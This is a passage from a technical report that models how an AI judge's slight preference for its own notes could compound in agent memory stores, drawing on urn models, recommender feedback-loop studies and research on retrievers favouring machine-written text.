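Even within a list, order affects how much exposure each item receives. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) imagine six job applicants ranked by relevance, three men with scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Employers give less attention to lower places, so each applicant's exposure is proportional to 1/log(1 + rank). The men's average relevance is only 0.03 higher, but they receive 64% of the exposure and the women 36%. Singh and Joachims note that prejudice among 3% of employers could account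 for the whole difference in relevance.

In all these versions the own share jumps and then stops rising, because the next round's scores do not depend on whose notes got the exposure. The gap also fades if the company installs a fair judge. Following 100 biased rounds, it is 2.5 points after 100 fair rounds and half a point after 900. When scores have little noise, though, half a point is still enough to keep an engineer's note off a strict list.

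### Case B: the store counts the votes

Now suppose the judge votes only on notes the software has shown, each pass adds one vote to a note's total, and the software shows notes in proportion to their totals. A note with many votes then gets more chances to earn another.

Mathematicians call this kind of process a Pólya urn. In the original version, an urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. In the support store, the balls are votes, one colour for own notes and the other for engineers' notes. A draw adds a ball only if the judge passes the note.

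Janson (2025), in *A note on Pólya urns*, uses a standard method that makes the growth easy to work out. Give every ball a clock that rings at random, on average once per unit of time, and treat each ring as a draw. The two colours then grow independently. Own votes increase at a rate of 0.55 per ball and engineers' votes at a rate of 0.50, so from equal starting totals:

growth of own votes ≈ e^(0.55t)

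growth of engineers' votes ≈ e^(0.50t)

odds = own votes / engineers' votes ≈ e^(0.05t) = (growth of engineers' votes)^0.1

The exponent is 0.55/0.50 − 1. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the same law for any two fixed rates. *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn* (May and Flournoy, 2009) proves the law for urns in which, as here, the number of balls added after a draw is random.

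This growth is very slow. When the engineers' votes have multiplied a thousandfold, the odds have only doubled, and the own share is 67%. For it to reach 90%, the votes would have to multiply by about 3.5 billion.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses the same urn to model software that sends police where officers have previously recorded crime. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to another, the share of officers sent to the second district approaches 100% with probability 1. The ratio of the two rates is 1.1, as in the support store. But the theorem describes the limit, and a real store may never get near it.

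May and Flournoy studied the urn as a way to assign patients in clinical trials, since it sends more of them to the treatment with better results. The mathematics is the same whether the extra successes come from a better drug or a biased judge.

Early on, luck matters more than a small bias. If the judge passes both kinds of note equally often, the own share still settles at a fixed value, but that value depends on chance. If each kind starts with one vote, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so one store in five would end with an own share of 80% or more. The range narrows with more starting votes. With ten votes each, 95% of stores end between 29% and 71%, and with 100 each, 95% end between 43% and 57%. Economists call this lasting effect of early chance "lock-in".

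A single lopsided store is therefore poor evidence of self-preference. Restarting several stores from the same notes would be a better test, because chance would put the engineers' notes ahead as often as the model's. Chance can also mask the five-point bias for a long time. By the time the bias alone would have doubled the odds, the engineers' notes would still be ahead in a third of stores that began with one vote each and in 6% of those that began with ten.

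Lock-in is more extreme if exposure rises faster than the vote total. Pemantle describes a market in which each new customer chooses a technology with a probability that depends on its market share raised to a power. If the power is greater than one, a single technology ends up with the whole market, and it may be the worse one. With a power of two, the support store would have a tipping point at an own share of 47.6%. The share would tend to rise towards 100% above that point and fall towards zero below it.

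Votes that do not depend on exposure counteract both luck and bias. In the policing model, residents report crimes regardless of where officers are sent, and Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the runaway effect without removing it. Suppose that such votes carry a fifth of the weight in the support store and are split equally between the two kinds of note. The own share then settles at 55% under the policing formula.

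The correction can be extremely slow if these votes are rare. Pemantle's survey includes an urn where each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other. The colours' shares always even out eventually, but the growth rates imply that an early lead in share halves only after the urn has grown by a factor of more than 10^150.

Real memory systems combine these features. *MEMOIR* (2026) estimates how much each retrieved memory contributed to an answer, by default from the words the two share, and updates an importance weight that affects later retrieval. It also gives a bonus to memories that the agent has seldom seen, which makes them more likely to be retrieved. It doesn't use a judge to assign credit, but relying on shared words could still favour notes that the answering model wrote.

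### Case C: the store has a fixed size

Growth is much faster in a store that holds a fixed number of notes and keeps only those that pass. In every round the judge reviews all the notes, the software deletes the failures, and new notes fill the gaps, with authors in the same proportion as among the survivors. If p is the own share before the review, the own share afterwards is:

new p = 0.55p / (0.55p + 0.50(1 − p))

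The engineers' new share has the same denominator, with 0.50(1 − p) on top. Dividing one by the other gives:

new odds = 1.1 × old odds

If the shares start equal, the odds after n rounds are 1.1^n. They reach 2.6 after 10 rounds (an own share of 72%), 10.8 after 25 (92%) and 117 after 50 (99%).

In the first round, the share of own notes rises from 50% to 52.4%, which is exactly the share of exposure they receive when exposure is proportional to averaged scores. In the second round it rises to 54.8%, because the judge applies the same preference to a store where own notes already make up more than half.

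Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). In their model, people pick from a generator's outputs, the generator trains on the ones they picked, and the cycle repeats. Each round multiplies an output's share by a factor that rises with its appeal, and eventually only the most appealing outputs remain. The process is slower when people choose from fewer candidates. If the support judge chose between two random notes at a time, favouring its own notes by 55 to 50, the odds would grow by about 5% a round instead of 10%, and the share of its own notes would reach 92% after 50 rounds.

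The rule for filling the gaps also affects the speed. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) simulates a platform with 495 users in one group and 505 in another. Users in the smaller group have a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation, and those in the larger group have a 50% chance. Users who receive none leave, and newcomers join each group in proportion to its current size. Over time, the larger group dominates. If the support store filled its gaps according to the shares before the deletions, its odds would also grow by about 5% a round.

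The same five-point bias compounds faster with a strict judge because growth depends on the ratio of the pass rates. If the judge passes 95% of its own notes and 90% of engineers' notes, its notes make up 63% of the total after ten rounds. If it passes 15% and 10%, they make up 98%.

In this model, the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount every round. Biologists use this relationship to measure natural selection. *Drosophila Adaptation to Viral Infection through Defensive Symbiont Evolution* applies it to competing strains of a bacterium in fruit flies, estimating the strength of selection from the strains' frequencies over 20 generations. A company could similarly plot the log odds of the own share of its store against the round number. A rising straight line would suggest that gains are compounding, but would not show whether bias or quality caused them.

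### Better notes, outside verdicts and fresh notes

The table shows the own share in the fixed-size store under different assumptions.

| Version of the fixed-size store | After 10 rounds | After 25 | After 50 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality, pass rates of 55% and 50% | 72% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Engineers' notes are better, pass rates of 55% and 53% | 59% | 72% | 86% | 100% |
| A fifth of verdicts come from an unbiased source | 68% | 87% | 98% | 100% |
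| New notes replace 5% of the store each round, half of them own | 67% | 77% | 79% | 79% |

In the second row, a fair judge would pass 53% of the engineers' notes and 50% of the model's, but self-preference lifts the model's rate to 55%. The odds grow by a factor of 55/53, about 1.04, each round. The model's notes are worse but still take over, though more slowly.

In the third row, the unbiased source passes half of all notes, regardless of who wrote them. The pass rate for the model's own notes becomes 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.54, so the odds grow by a factor of 1.08. Diluting the bias slows the growth but cannot stop it, because a source that passes equally good notes at the same rate does not reverse the gains the model's notes have already made. An unbiased source does more when the notes differ in quality. If the engineers' notes deserve a pass rate of 53% and the model's deserve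 50%, unbiased verdicts on two fifths of the notes would lower the model's rate to 53% and halt the growth. A larger fraction would let the better notes recover.

Fresh notes have a different effect, because they keep adding to the engineers' side however small it has become. Each round the software applies the usual rule, keeps 95% of the result and adds 2.5% of own notes from the new arrivals:

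new p = 0.95 × 1.1p / (1 + 0.1p) + 0.025

Setting the new p equal to the old one gives 0.1p² − 0.0475p − 0.025 = 0, whose positive solution is 0.79. At that level, the bias adds as much to the own share as the new notes take away. The own share would settle at 95% if 1% of the store were replaced each round, and at 59% if 20% were replaced.

Who writes the new notes matters as much as how many there are. If the model writes nine out of ten of them, its own share in the 5% version settles at 96%. With an unbiased judge it would settle at 90%, so only six percentage points are due to entrenchment.

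Fresh notes also determine whether the store recovers when the company replaces the judge with an even-handed one. Without fresh notes, the new judge multiplies both shares by the same factor, so a store that has reached 92% own notes stays at 92%. If fresh notes make up 5% of the store each round and half of them are own notes, about half of the excess over 50% disappears within 14 rounds.

So far we have assumed that the judge's preference is fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose tastes drift towards whatever a generator shows them. When the generator trains only on what users pick, an item with a large enough early advantage takes over, and the users' tastes settle on it. Mixing in enough outside data each round leads to the same balanced outcome from any starting point. The paper models people, but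 a judge whose idea of a good note followed the notes it had recently read might behave similarly.

### What growth requires

All three designs satisfy Premises 1 and 2, but only Cases B and C satisfy Premise 3, because in those cases a gain in one round makes further gains more likely in the next. Growth is slow if past success only brings more chances to win votes, and fast if each round multiplies the shares. Growth also requires the bias to outweigh any quality advantage the other notes have. Outside votes or fresh notes can stop growth early if they keep arriving regardless of what the judge prefers.

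Feedback can also level off by itself. Asadolahi and colleagues measured this in an agent that writes database queries and grades its own answers, though the feedback they studied concerned errors, not authorship. The agent failed on 32% of tasks when the memories it retrieved were clean and on 61% when all of them were wrong but trusted. When grading, it accepted 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. If it always failed at the clean-memory rate, 28% of trusted memories would be wrong. Allowing for the feedback raises the prediction to 45%, and the observed figure was 42%. The feedback levelled off because bad memories made further errors more likely but far from certain.

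### Objections to the model

Real differences in quality may outweigh the bias. The Llama judge in the story-feedback study had a gap of 2.6 points. If the same gap applied to pass rates in the fixed-size store and all notes were equally good, the model's share would reach 93% after 50 rounds. But if a fair judge would pass 53% of the engineers' notes and 50% of the model's, the model's share would fall despite the same bias. The comparisons of near-equal answers also found that some judges disfavour their own answers.

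A bias too small to make the model's own notes dominate can still slow their decline when they are weaker. Suppose the engineers' notes pass 57% of the time, and the model's own notes pass 55% of the time when they should pass 50%. After 50 rounds, the share of the model's own notes falls to 14%, but an unbiased judge would have reduced it to 0.1%.

The bias may also shrink as models change. Chen and colleagues found in *Beyond the Surface* that the data used in a judge's later training influence its self-preference and can help reduce it. If the five-point bias halved every ten rounds, the own share in the fixed-size store would level off at about 87%, well below 99%. The share would not fall on its own, because a shrinking bias adds less each round but does not reverse earlier gains.

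Finally, not all notes compete with one another. A note about timeouts and a note about billing answer different questions, so retrieval by similarity keeps them apart. If the model's own notes and engineers' notes overlapped on only 30% of questions, and exposure on the rest stayed evenly split, the model's notes would get 65% of the exposure overall even with 99% on the contested questions. Counting votes separately for each topic would also limit the spread of bias, but each topic would have fewer votes, so chance in the early votes would matter more.

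This protection depends on how the software treats notes that it does not show. *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) multiplies a memory's retention score by a decay factor when the memory was eligible for retrieval but not selected, and the penalty gets heavier each time this happens again. Memories outside the candidate pool keep their scores. Under that rule, an engineer's note about an old storage controller keeps its score while customers ask about other things. In a store that deletes every note that fails a general review, the judge could remove the note before anyone asks about the controller.

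## What recommender systems show about rankings fed by their own results

Shops and video services ranked products and films by how customers had reacted to earlier rankings long before language models graded notes. Research on these recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show each user, provides the longest record on whether saved reactions steer exposure (Premise 2) and whether exposure brings more favourable reactions (Premise 3). Most of it does not address Premise 1, because a recommender does not usually write the items it ranks.

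### From a click to the next ranking

Suppose a film service shows a viewer ten titles out of several thousand. The viewer can click only on those ten. The service saves the clicks, retrains its model on them, and uses the new model to choose the next ten.

Saved clicks are a distorted record of what people like. A viewer who has never clicked on a particular western may dislike westerns, or may never have been shown it. Researchers call this problem exposure bias. A model that treats every missing click as dislike will rank the western low, so the viewer still won't see it.

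Popularity bias can start with an early lead in clicks. Suppose two films are equally good, but one was on the front page in its first week and has 500 clicks, while the other has 20. A model trained on clicks predicts more interest in the first film and shows it to more people, which brings it still more clicks.

Even an accurate ranking can shut items out. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with two groups of 100 users and one group of ten. One creator's work is worth 0.9 to everyone in the large groups but only 0.2 to the small group. Another creator's work is worth 0.9 to the small group and much less to the others. If the platform shows each user their favourite, the second creator gets about 5% of the exposure. Creators who get less than 10% tend to leave, and once the second creator has gone, the small group is left with work worth 0.2 to them. A store that deletes rarely used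 notes could lose an engineer's advice on an old storage controller in the same way, even if the judge rated every note correctly.

### Growth in simulations

The best-known studies of the loop are simulations. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes a simulation of 100 users with fixed tastes. At every step, ten new items arrived and each user chose one item they had not chosen before. The simulation multiplied each item's appeal to the user by rank^(−0.8), so an item in tenth place had to be about six times as appealing as the item in first place to be chosen over it.

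The team measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, and compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes. When they trained each recommender only once, after 50 steps, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When they retrained after every step, it kept rising for every recommender except one that ranked items at random. Users did not like their choices correspondingly more, and those who did worst generally had the most overlap above the ideal level.

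The contrast supports Premise 3, because the excess lasted only where new reactions kept entering the ranking. The comparison is imperfect, because the retrained recommenders also took over earlier, after ten steps. Overlap between users also differs from concentration on a few items. Two of the recommenders produced similar overlap, but one spread users' choices much less evenly across the items. A store's own share measures concentration, so it could rise without much change in how similar the answers to different customers were.

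Chaney and colleagues kept tastes fixed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked what happens if seeing an item changes a user's interest in it. In their simplest version, interest μ changes each time the system shows the item:

new μ = (1 + k) · μ + b

Interest stays constant at only one level, −b/k. If k is −0.1, a user who starts away from that level moves towards it, and ten showings remove about 65% of the distance. If k is +0.1, ten showings multiply the distance by 2.6, and interest keeps moving towards one extreme or the other. In general, interest settles at −b/k if k is between −2 and 0, and moves further and further away from it if k is positive.

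Jiang and colleagues also proved results for interest that moves partly by chance. Suppose that, above some level, interest always has some probability of rising further, and below it, some probability of falling further. If the recommender keeps showing the item forever, interest will eventually pass any limit, though it may come back. It moves to an extreme permanently if each step has a maximum size and, once interest is far from the centre, its average movement outwards per step stays above some minimum. Under these conditions, the recommender can change how fast this happens but can prevent it only by no longer showing the item.

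In one simulation, each recommender repeatedly showed a user five items out of 100. Showing items at random changed the user's interests most slowly. Two standard learning algorithms changed them faster, and a recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly was faster still, so better prediction sped up the loop. The fastest recommender always chose the most self-reinforcing items. Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed its list to the five items whose appeal grew most with exposure.

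New items helped only if the recommender showed them. An algorithm that always showed unseen items first stopped the runaway growth even when new items arrived more and more slowly. The two recommenders with perfect information never stopped it, however fast the pool grew. By the same logic, new notes from engineers would not limit the agent's own share of a support store if the software never showed those notes to the agent.

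Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from real data, about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. They ran three recommendation algorithms for 20 rounds, adding simulated choices to the users' profiles after each round. If D is the number of ratings already saved, K the number added and θ the extra popularity of the recommended films over those in the data, then:

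rise in average popularity = K · θ / (D + K)

The average rises whenever θ is positive, but more slowly when there are many old ratings. In the simulation, all three algorithms recommended increasingly popular films, and the share of the catalogue they recommended to anyone shrank.

The effect was stronger for women, who made up 28% of the users. Their profiles drifted further from their original mix of genres than men's did, and moved towards the mix of the whole population, where men had supplied 75% of the ratings. The women in this experiment correspond to customers with less common questions, not to the engineers who write notes. Mansoury and colleagues report the results only as curves, without effect sizes.

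The simulated viewers' own tastes also had almost no effect. Whether they accepted a film depended only on its place in the list, so they could not correct a bad ranking by choosing the fifth film over the first because it suited them better. The experiment shows how popularity bias grows when viewers' reactions largely follow the ranking, so it may overstate how much the bias grows with real viewers.

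### Evidence from live systems

There is less evidence from real users, and it is more mixed. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers for corrections tested over repeated rounds of a loop or with live users, and only 24 qualified. Fourteen used only simulation, seven used only live tests and three used both. Of the ten with live tests, seven reported only performance, such as click rates, and no measure of fairness. An earlier survey they cite found that 115 of 127 studies had tested their methods offline without updating the model, so those studies could not detect growth in bias.

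*Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020) examined records from a real shopping platform. Users who followed the recommendations tended to click on a narrowing range of products, but this tendency was weaker in their purchases. *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems* (2021) found evidence of feedback-loop bias in real recommendation data. Correcting for the bias reduced prediction errors and made the recommendations more varied. According to the paper, earlier work had demonstrated the bias mainly by simulation.

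Other field studies have had different results. Jiang and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which people's own choices limited the political views they saw more than the algorithm did. They also cite several studies of online news that found little sign of a bubble. The results may differ partly because researchers measure different things. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes how recommenders can widen the range of items that each person explores while concentrating total demand on fewer items. A support agent could likewise draw on more notes for each customer while concentrating its overall use on fewer notes.

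Some growth in popularity is also deserved. Stoecker and colleagues point out that the same loop can bring a good item to more people, and that it is hard to tell whether an item is popular because of its quality or because the system promoted it. De Pasquale and colleagues say that researchers still lack validated models of how these systems change over time, and that long-term data are hard to get. Evidence from live systems shows that recommendations affect the reactions later used to train the system, but it is not enough to estimate how fast a typical bias grows.

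### Machine-written text in the loop

*Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a self-preference loop. The researchers had language models rewrite Amazon descriptions of health, beauty and sports products without changing their meaning. Recommenders then predicted which product a user would review next, ranking the human and machine-written descriptions in the same list. In a check on 50 examples from each category, human raters had no clear preference between the two versions.

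The experiment had three phases. In the first, the researchers trained the recommenders on human text only and added the machine copies at the test stage. ChatGPT's copies ranked higher than the human text in 21 of the 24 combinations of four recommender types, two text encoders and three product categories. In the second phase, the researchers replaced a growing share of each user's history with machine copies, and the preference for machine text grew with that share.

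In the third phase, simulated users clicked on items in the mixed list, and their clicks became the next round's training data. The share of machine text in the clicks determined its share in the users' histories. The preference for machine text rose over the rounds and then levelled off.

The table gives results for health products. Each figure is the ranking score for human text minus the score for machine text, as a percentage of their average. A negative figure means machine text ranked higher.

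| Recommender | After training on human text | In the loop, without correction |
|---|---|---|
| GRU4Rec | −17 | −122 |
| SASRec | −37 | −122 |
| BERT4Rec | −15 | −109 |
| LRURec | +5 | −120 |

A score of −122 means that machine text scored about four times as high as human text. The two columns come from different set-ups, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the growth. The last row is odd because a loop that only compounded LRURec's initial preference should have pushed it towards human text. Either the machine-written copies already held more of the very top places, which this score does not measure separately, or something in the retraining favoured them.

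The recommenders also became less accurate, with their ranking scores falling by 3 to 16 points on a 100-point scale between the first and twentieth rounds. Zhou and colleagues limited the preference by penalising any difference between a model's scores for a description and for its rewritten copy. Earlier corrections, which did not account for the loop, eventually made the recommenders favour human text instead.

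The main loop used an extreme model in which users looked only at the first item in the list, which meant the recommender always trained next on its own top choice. But the preference also grew with three other click models learned from data, so the result does not depend entirely on the extreme model.

This is evidence for Premises 2 and 3, but it concerns a general preference for machine text, not self-preference. The recommenders wrote none of the copies; they used BERT and RoBERTa, older language models that turn text into embeddings, to process text by ChatGPT and others. Search engines can have a similar source bias. The experiment shows that a ranker's preference for one kind of author can grow through its own results when the texts have the same meaning, but not that a judge's preference for its own notes would grow at the same rate.

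### How far clicks resemble verdicts

Human users have tastes that the ranker did not create, and those tastes can correct its rankings. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed an experiment in which 14,000 people could listen to unknown songs and download them. Seeing what others had downloaded influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

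*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 website comments, some of which randomly received an artificial upvote or downvote. Later readers corrected for the artificial downvotes, so those comments ended up with about the same ratings as untouched ones, but comments given an artificial upvote went on to attract more upvotes. Self-preference resembles the artificial upvote, so even human reviewers might not correct for it if they could see the judge's scores.

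A judge that reviews its own store brings no outside taste. If it overrates a note because the prose is familiar, the prose will be just as familiar at the next review. The simulated users of Mansoury and Zhou are unrealistic as people, but in this respect they are more like such a judge than real customers are. They still exaggerate the problem, because a user who always clicks on the first item never disagrees with the ranking, while a judge that passes 55% of its own notes and 50% of the engineers' often does.

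A film service has to wait for someone to watch the western, however, while a support company can have its judge score every note tonight, including notes nobody has used. Notes go unscored only if the company chooses to save money, so the film service's kind of exposure bias need not arise. If every note is scored and the scores are averaged, as in Case A, a constant bias raises the own share only once. But EARM's judge scores a shrinking share of the candidates, and a system that saves money this way can drift back towards incomplete records.

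Reading a note also doesn't reveal whether its advice works. The company learns that only when someone uses the note and the server starts or fails to start, so exposure bias affects even the results that could correct the judge. Suppose the agent has used its own note 200 times, with 120 successes, and an engineer's note five times, with three. Both have worked 60% of the time, but five uses are too few to rule out a true success rate as low as 15% or as high as 95%. Software will rank the agent's note far ahead whether it sorts by total successes or by the lowest success rate consistent with the results. Showing some notes at random would supply more results for the rarely used ones.

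The runaway interests that Jiang and colleagues studied carry over less well, because scoring a note repeatedly doesn't change a language model with fixed weights the way hearing a song repeatedly may make a person fonder of it. A similar effect could occur if the judge's input includes a note's earlier scores and they influence the new one, or if the company retrains the judge on the judge's own verdicts.

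Popularity bias carries over to stores that count votes or successes, where a note's early lead can come from being entered first rather than from luck or self-preference. If the agent writes its note a minute after closing a ticket and the engineers write theirs on Friday, the agent's note can collect successes for several days before it has any competition. To measure how much of its lead comes from the judge's self-preference, the company would have to compare notes that entered the store at the same time.

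## Search systems that rank and grade machine-written text

A search index can feed a model's writing back to it even if nobody saves a score. Suppose the hosting company publishes its support agent's answers on a public help site, and a search engine indexes them. When a customer later asks a similar question, the agent searches the web, finds its own earlier answer and bases a new one on it. The company publishes the new answer too, and the search engine indexes it as well.

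The retriever, which fetches documents for a query, calculates new relevance scores for every search, so only the text carries over from one round to the next. This is the second route in Premise 3, where reading entries leads a model to write more like them.

A retriever may also have a source bias, meaning that it ranks machine-written text above human text of the same meaning, or the reverse. This differs from self-preference because the retriever is usually a different model from the writer, and often one that cannot write answers. A retriever that raises the rank of all machine-written pages equally helps the support agent's pages against the engineers' pages, but not against pages by other companies' models. How much the agent's share of the search results rises depends on how much of the machine-written text in the index the agent wrote.

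### Ten rounds of answers added to the index

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated this loop in *Spiral of Silence*, using models that are now several generations old. They started with 200 questions from each of four datasets and an index of human-written text. In the first round, five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, each wrote a short background document for every question from memory, and the team added these to the index. In each later round, a search method fetched five documents per question, each model read them and wrote a new one, and the team added it to the index after deleting phrases such as "As an AI language model". They tested ten search methods, keeping each one fixed for all ten rounds.

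After the first round, the index held only five machine-written documents per question, but these took 81% to 86% of the top five places, depending on the dataset, with an embedding-based retriever called BGE. With BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, they took 20% to 58%. By the tenth round, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results on every dataset.

The team counted a search as accurate if at least one of the top five documents contained the correct answer. Between the first round and the last, accuracy fell by an average of 21.4% on the Natural Questions dataset and 19.4% on PopQA. These figures do not measure the change from human text alone, because their starting point already includes the first batch of machine text, which had usually raised accuracy. On a third dataset, TriviaQA, that batch raised BM25's accuracy from 62.5% to 82.0%.

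The accuracy of the models' answers hardly changed, because the loop affected two kinds of question differently. When a model knew the answer, it repeated that answer every round until nearly all of the top five documents contained it. Those searches already counted as accurate, so the extra copies didn't change the score. When a model was wrong, its documents pushed down the human pages that had the right answer, making accurate searches inaccurate. After the early rounds, few answers switched between right and wrong. This error retention left the models with less chance of finding a page that could correct them.

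Source bias may account for only part of the human text's decline. Each round added five machine-written documents per question and no human ones, so by the tenth round each question had about 50, enough to fill the top 50 places. The models wrote each document to answer that exact question, so many may have deserved a high rank. The number of new documents also stayed the same however often the old ones appeared in the results so, unlike in Cases B and C, the machine share did not compound. The experiment is closer to a store in which models write all the new notes. A comparison run in which the models kept writing from memory would show what reading their earlier answers added.

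Replacing the models did not keep human text in the top results. In a separate run with BM25, the team began with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters and switched to larger models in later rounds. On Natural Questions, the human share of the top five results fell from 77.7% to 5.8%. Answer accuracy rose from 29.5% to 33.7%, but the share of searches with a correct answer in the top 20 fell from 68.5% to 47.5%. Documents by the smallest model still held 12.5% of the top five places at the end, so a weak model's writing, like a saved score, can stay in use after the company has replaced the model.

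Chen and colleagues also added documents to the index that supported a false answer to each question. The models kept repeating many of these false answers throughout the ten rounds, although the number of correct answers rose slightly. In the main experiment, two filters slowed the loss of human text but did not stop it. One removed documents that a detector classed as machine-written. It kept the human share of the top five results above 30% on Natural Questions, but the models' answers became less accurate on all four datasets, possibly because the detector also removed useful human pages. The other filter, which targeted repetitive results, did not harm the answers but preserved little human text.

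### When most of the available pages are synthetic

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, used newer models and measured how the share of machine-written pages among those available affects their share of the search results. They collected ten web pages from Google for each of 1,000 queries. GPT-5-nano then wrote 20 more pages per query in the style of a search-optimisation specialist, each combining material from several of the original pages. The team added these one at a time until they made up 67% of the pool. In a second test, they used misleading pages instead, which the model drafted as clickbait and then altered by replacing facts with plausible errors.

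The table shows the percentage of the top ten results that were synthetic. GPT-5-nano was also the language-model ranker and wrote the final answers. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, checked those answers against reference answers.

| Synthetic pages and ranker | Pool 33% synthetic | Pool 50% | Pool 67% | Answer accuracy, from no synthetic pages to 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-optimised, BM25 | 42.9% | 68.1% | 81.0% | 68.2% → 67.7% |
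| Search-optimised, language model | 45.1% | 76.0% | 80.0% | 68.4% → 70.2% |
| Misleading, BM25 | 14.0% | 24.3% | 19.0% | 68.2% → 65.6% |
| Misleading, language model | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.09% | 68.4% → 67.9% |

With search-optimised pages, both rankers returned a larger share of synthetic text than the pool contained, while answers stayed about as accurate. A company that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that synthetic text had replaced four fifths of its evidence.

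The synthetic pages' greater accuracy justified some of that exposure. The checking model marked 67% of the search-optimised pages as correct, compared with 52% of the originals. A ranker that chose only correct pages and treated them all alike would have filled 72% of the final top ten with synthetic pages. That leaves eight or nine percentage points for other causes, such as the keywords that the prompt told the model to include.

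Self-preference could have helped the language-model ranker's results, since the same model wrote the synthetic pages. When half the pool was synthetic, the ranker showed more synthetic pages than BM25, but by the end the two were almost level. It also excluded nearly all the misleading pages, which GPT-5-nano had written too, so it did not favour its own model's text regardless of content. Factual errors alone do not explain these exclusions, because the checking model judged about 38% of the misleading pages correct, and the ranker excluded those along with the rest. It may have ranked the misleading pages lower because of their clickbait style or because they answered the query less directly.

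Yu and colleagues prepared all the synthetic pages in advance and never returned the model's answers to the pool, so their 20 rounds test different levels of contamination rather than a feedback loop. The results show how strongly a ranker can amplify machine text in a single step. *Spiral of Silence* could not separate this amplification from the effect of the growing number of documents.

### Where source bias comes from

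Dai and colleagues first reported source bias, and later work by Wang and colleagues suggested that retrievers inherit a preference for text with low perplexity. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the original finding but noted that all four retrievers they used had been fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people have marked as relevant. The bias might therefore come from this training instead of from the way such retrievers work.

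To find out, they compared retrievers before and after different kinds of training, using human-written passages and Llama 2's rewrites of them. The clearest case is a retriever called Contriever. The table uses the same measure as the earlier table for recommenders, but counts only the top result. Negative figures again mean machine text ranked higher.

| Contriever's training | Tested on SciFact | Tested on Natural Questions |
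|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| Then MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Or then human passages from the test dataset | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Or then machine-written versions of those passages | −57.1 | −49.7 |

The same retriever can thus favour either kind of text, depending on its training. The last row matters most for a feedback loop. If a company retrains its retriever on a store full of machine text, the retriever may come to favour machine text more strongly and rank it higher in the next round of results.

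The other three retrievers in the study give weaker support. According to the paper's abstract, MS MARCO training consistently moves rankings towards machine text. After this training, seven of the eight combinations of retriever and dataset favoured machine text, but three of the eight had moved towards human text from a much stronger machine preference. Two of the retrievers also became far worse at finding the right passage on SciFact, so their remaining preferences may be poor evidence of how a working search system behaves.

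*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from a larger comparison of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text in all 70 results, though some of the differences were small. The other eight had no common preference. When the team fine-tuned three of those eight on MS MARCO, the new versions favoured machine text in 38 of 42 results.

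They also proposed a mechanism. During training, a retriever sees a question with a passage marked relevant (a positive) and other passages that are not (negatives), and learns to score the positive higher. In the ideal case, up to a constant:

score of passage d for question q = log [ p(d | positive for q) / p(d | negative for q) ]

Any feature more common among positives than negatives raises this score, even if it is unrelated to the question. Suppose that 60% of positives and 50% of negatives are in fluent prose, and that fluency is unrelated to meaning. A fluent passage then gains log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, and a clumsy one loses 0.22, so a fluent passage scores 0.41 higher on every question than a clumsy one with the same information. These percentages are only an illustration, but Huang and colleagues found that the positives in MS MARCO have lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than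 the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways.

The two papers seem to disagree about perplexity. Xion and Nejdl took pairs of human and machine passages with the same meaning and checked how often a retriever scored the more predictable passage higher. The rate was about 50%, as expected by chance, and only 42.2% for the original Contriever on SciFact. However, they measured predictability by attaching a standard word-prediction component to a retriever whose internal representations had since changed. This is a weakness because poor measurements would also push the rate towards 50%.

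But the other paper's figures support the same conclusion. Across 57.6 million pairs of questions and passages, the correlation between perplexity and score was between −0.021 and −0.033, so perplexity accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. It may be one sign of the style that retrievers learn to score highly, but it cannot be the main thing they respond to. These figures don't directly measure the role of perplexity in judges' self-preference, since judges are different models with different training.

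Keyword search does not learn from relevance labels in this way. *Spiral of Silence* found that BM25 returned fewer machine-written texts than the embedding-based retrievers did, and *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that keyword methods vary in whether they favor human or machine text.

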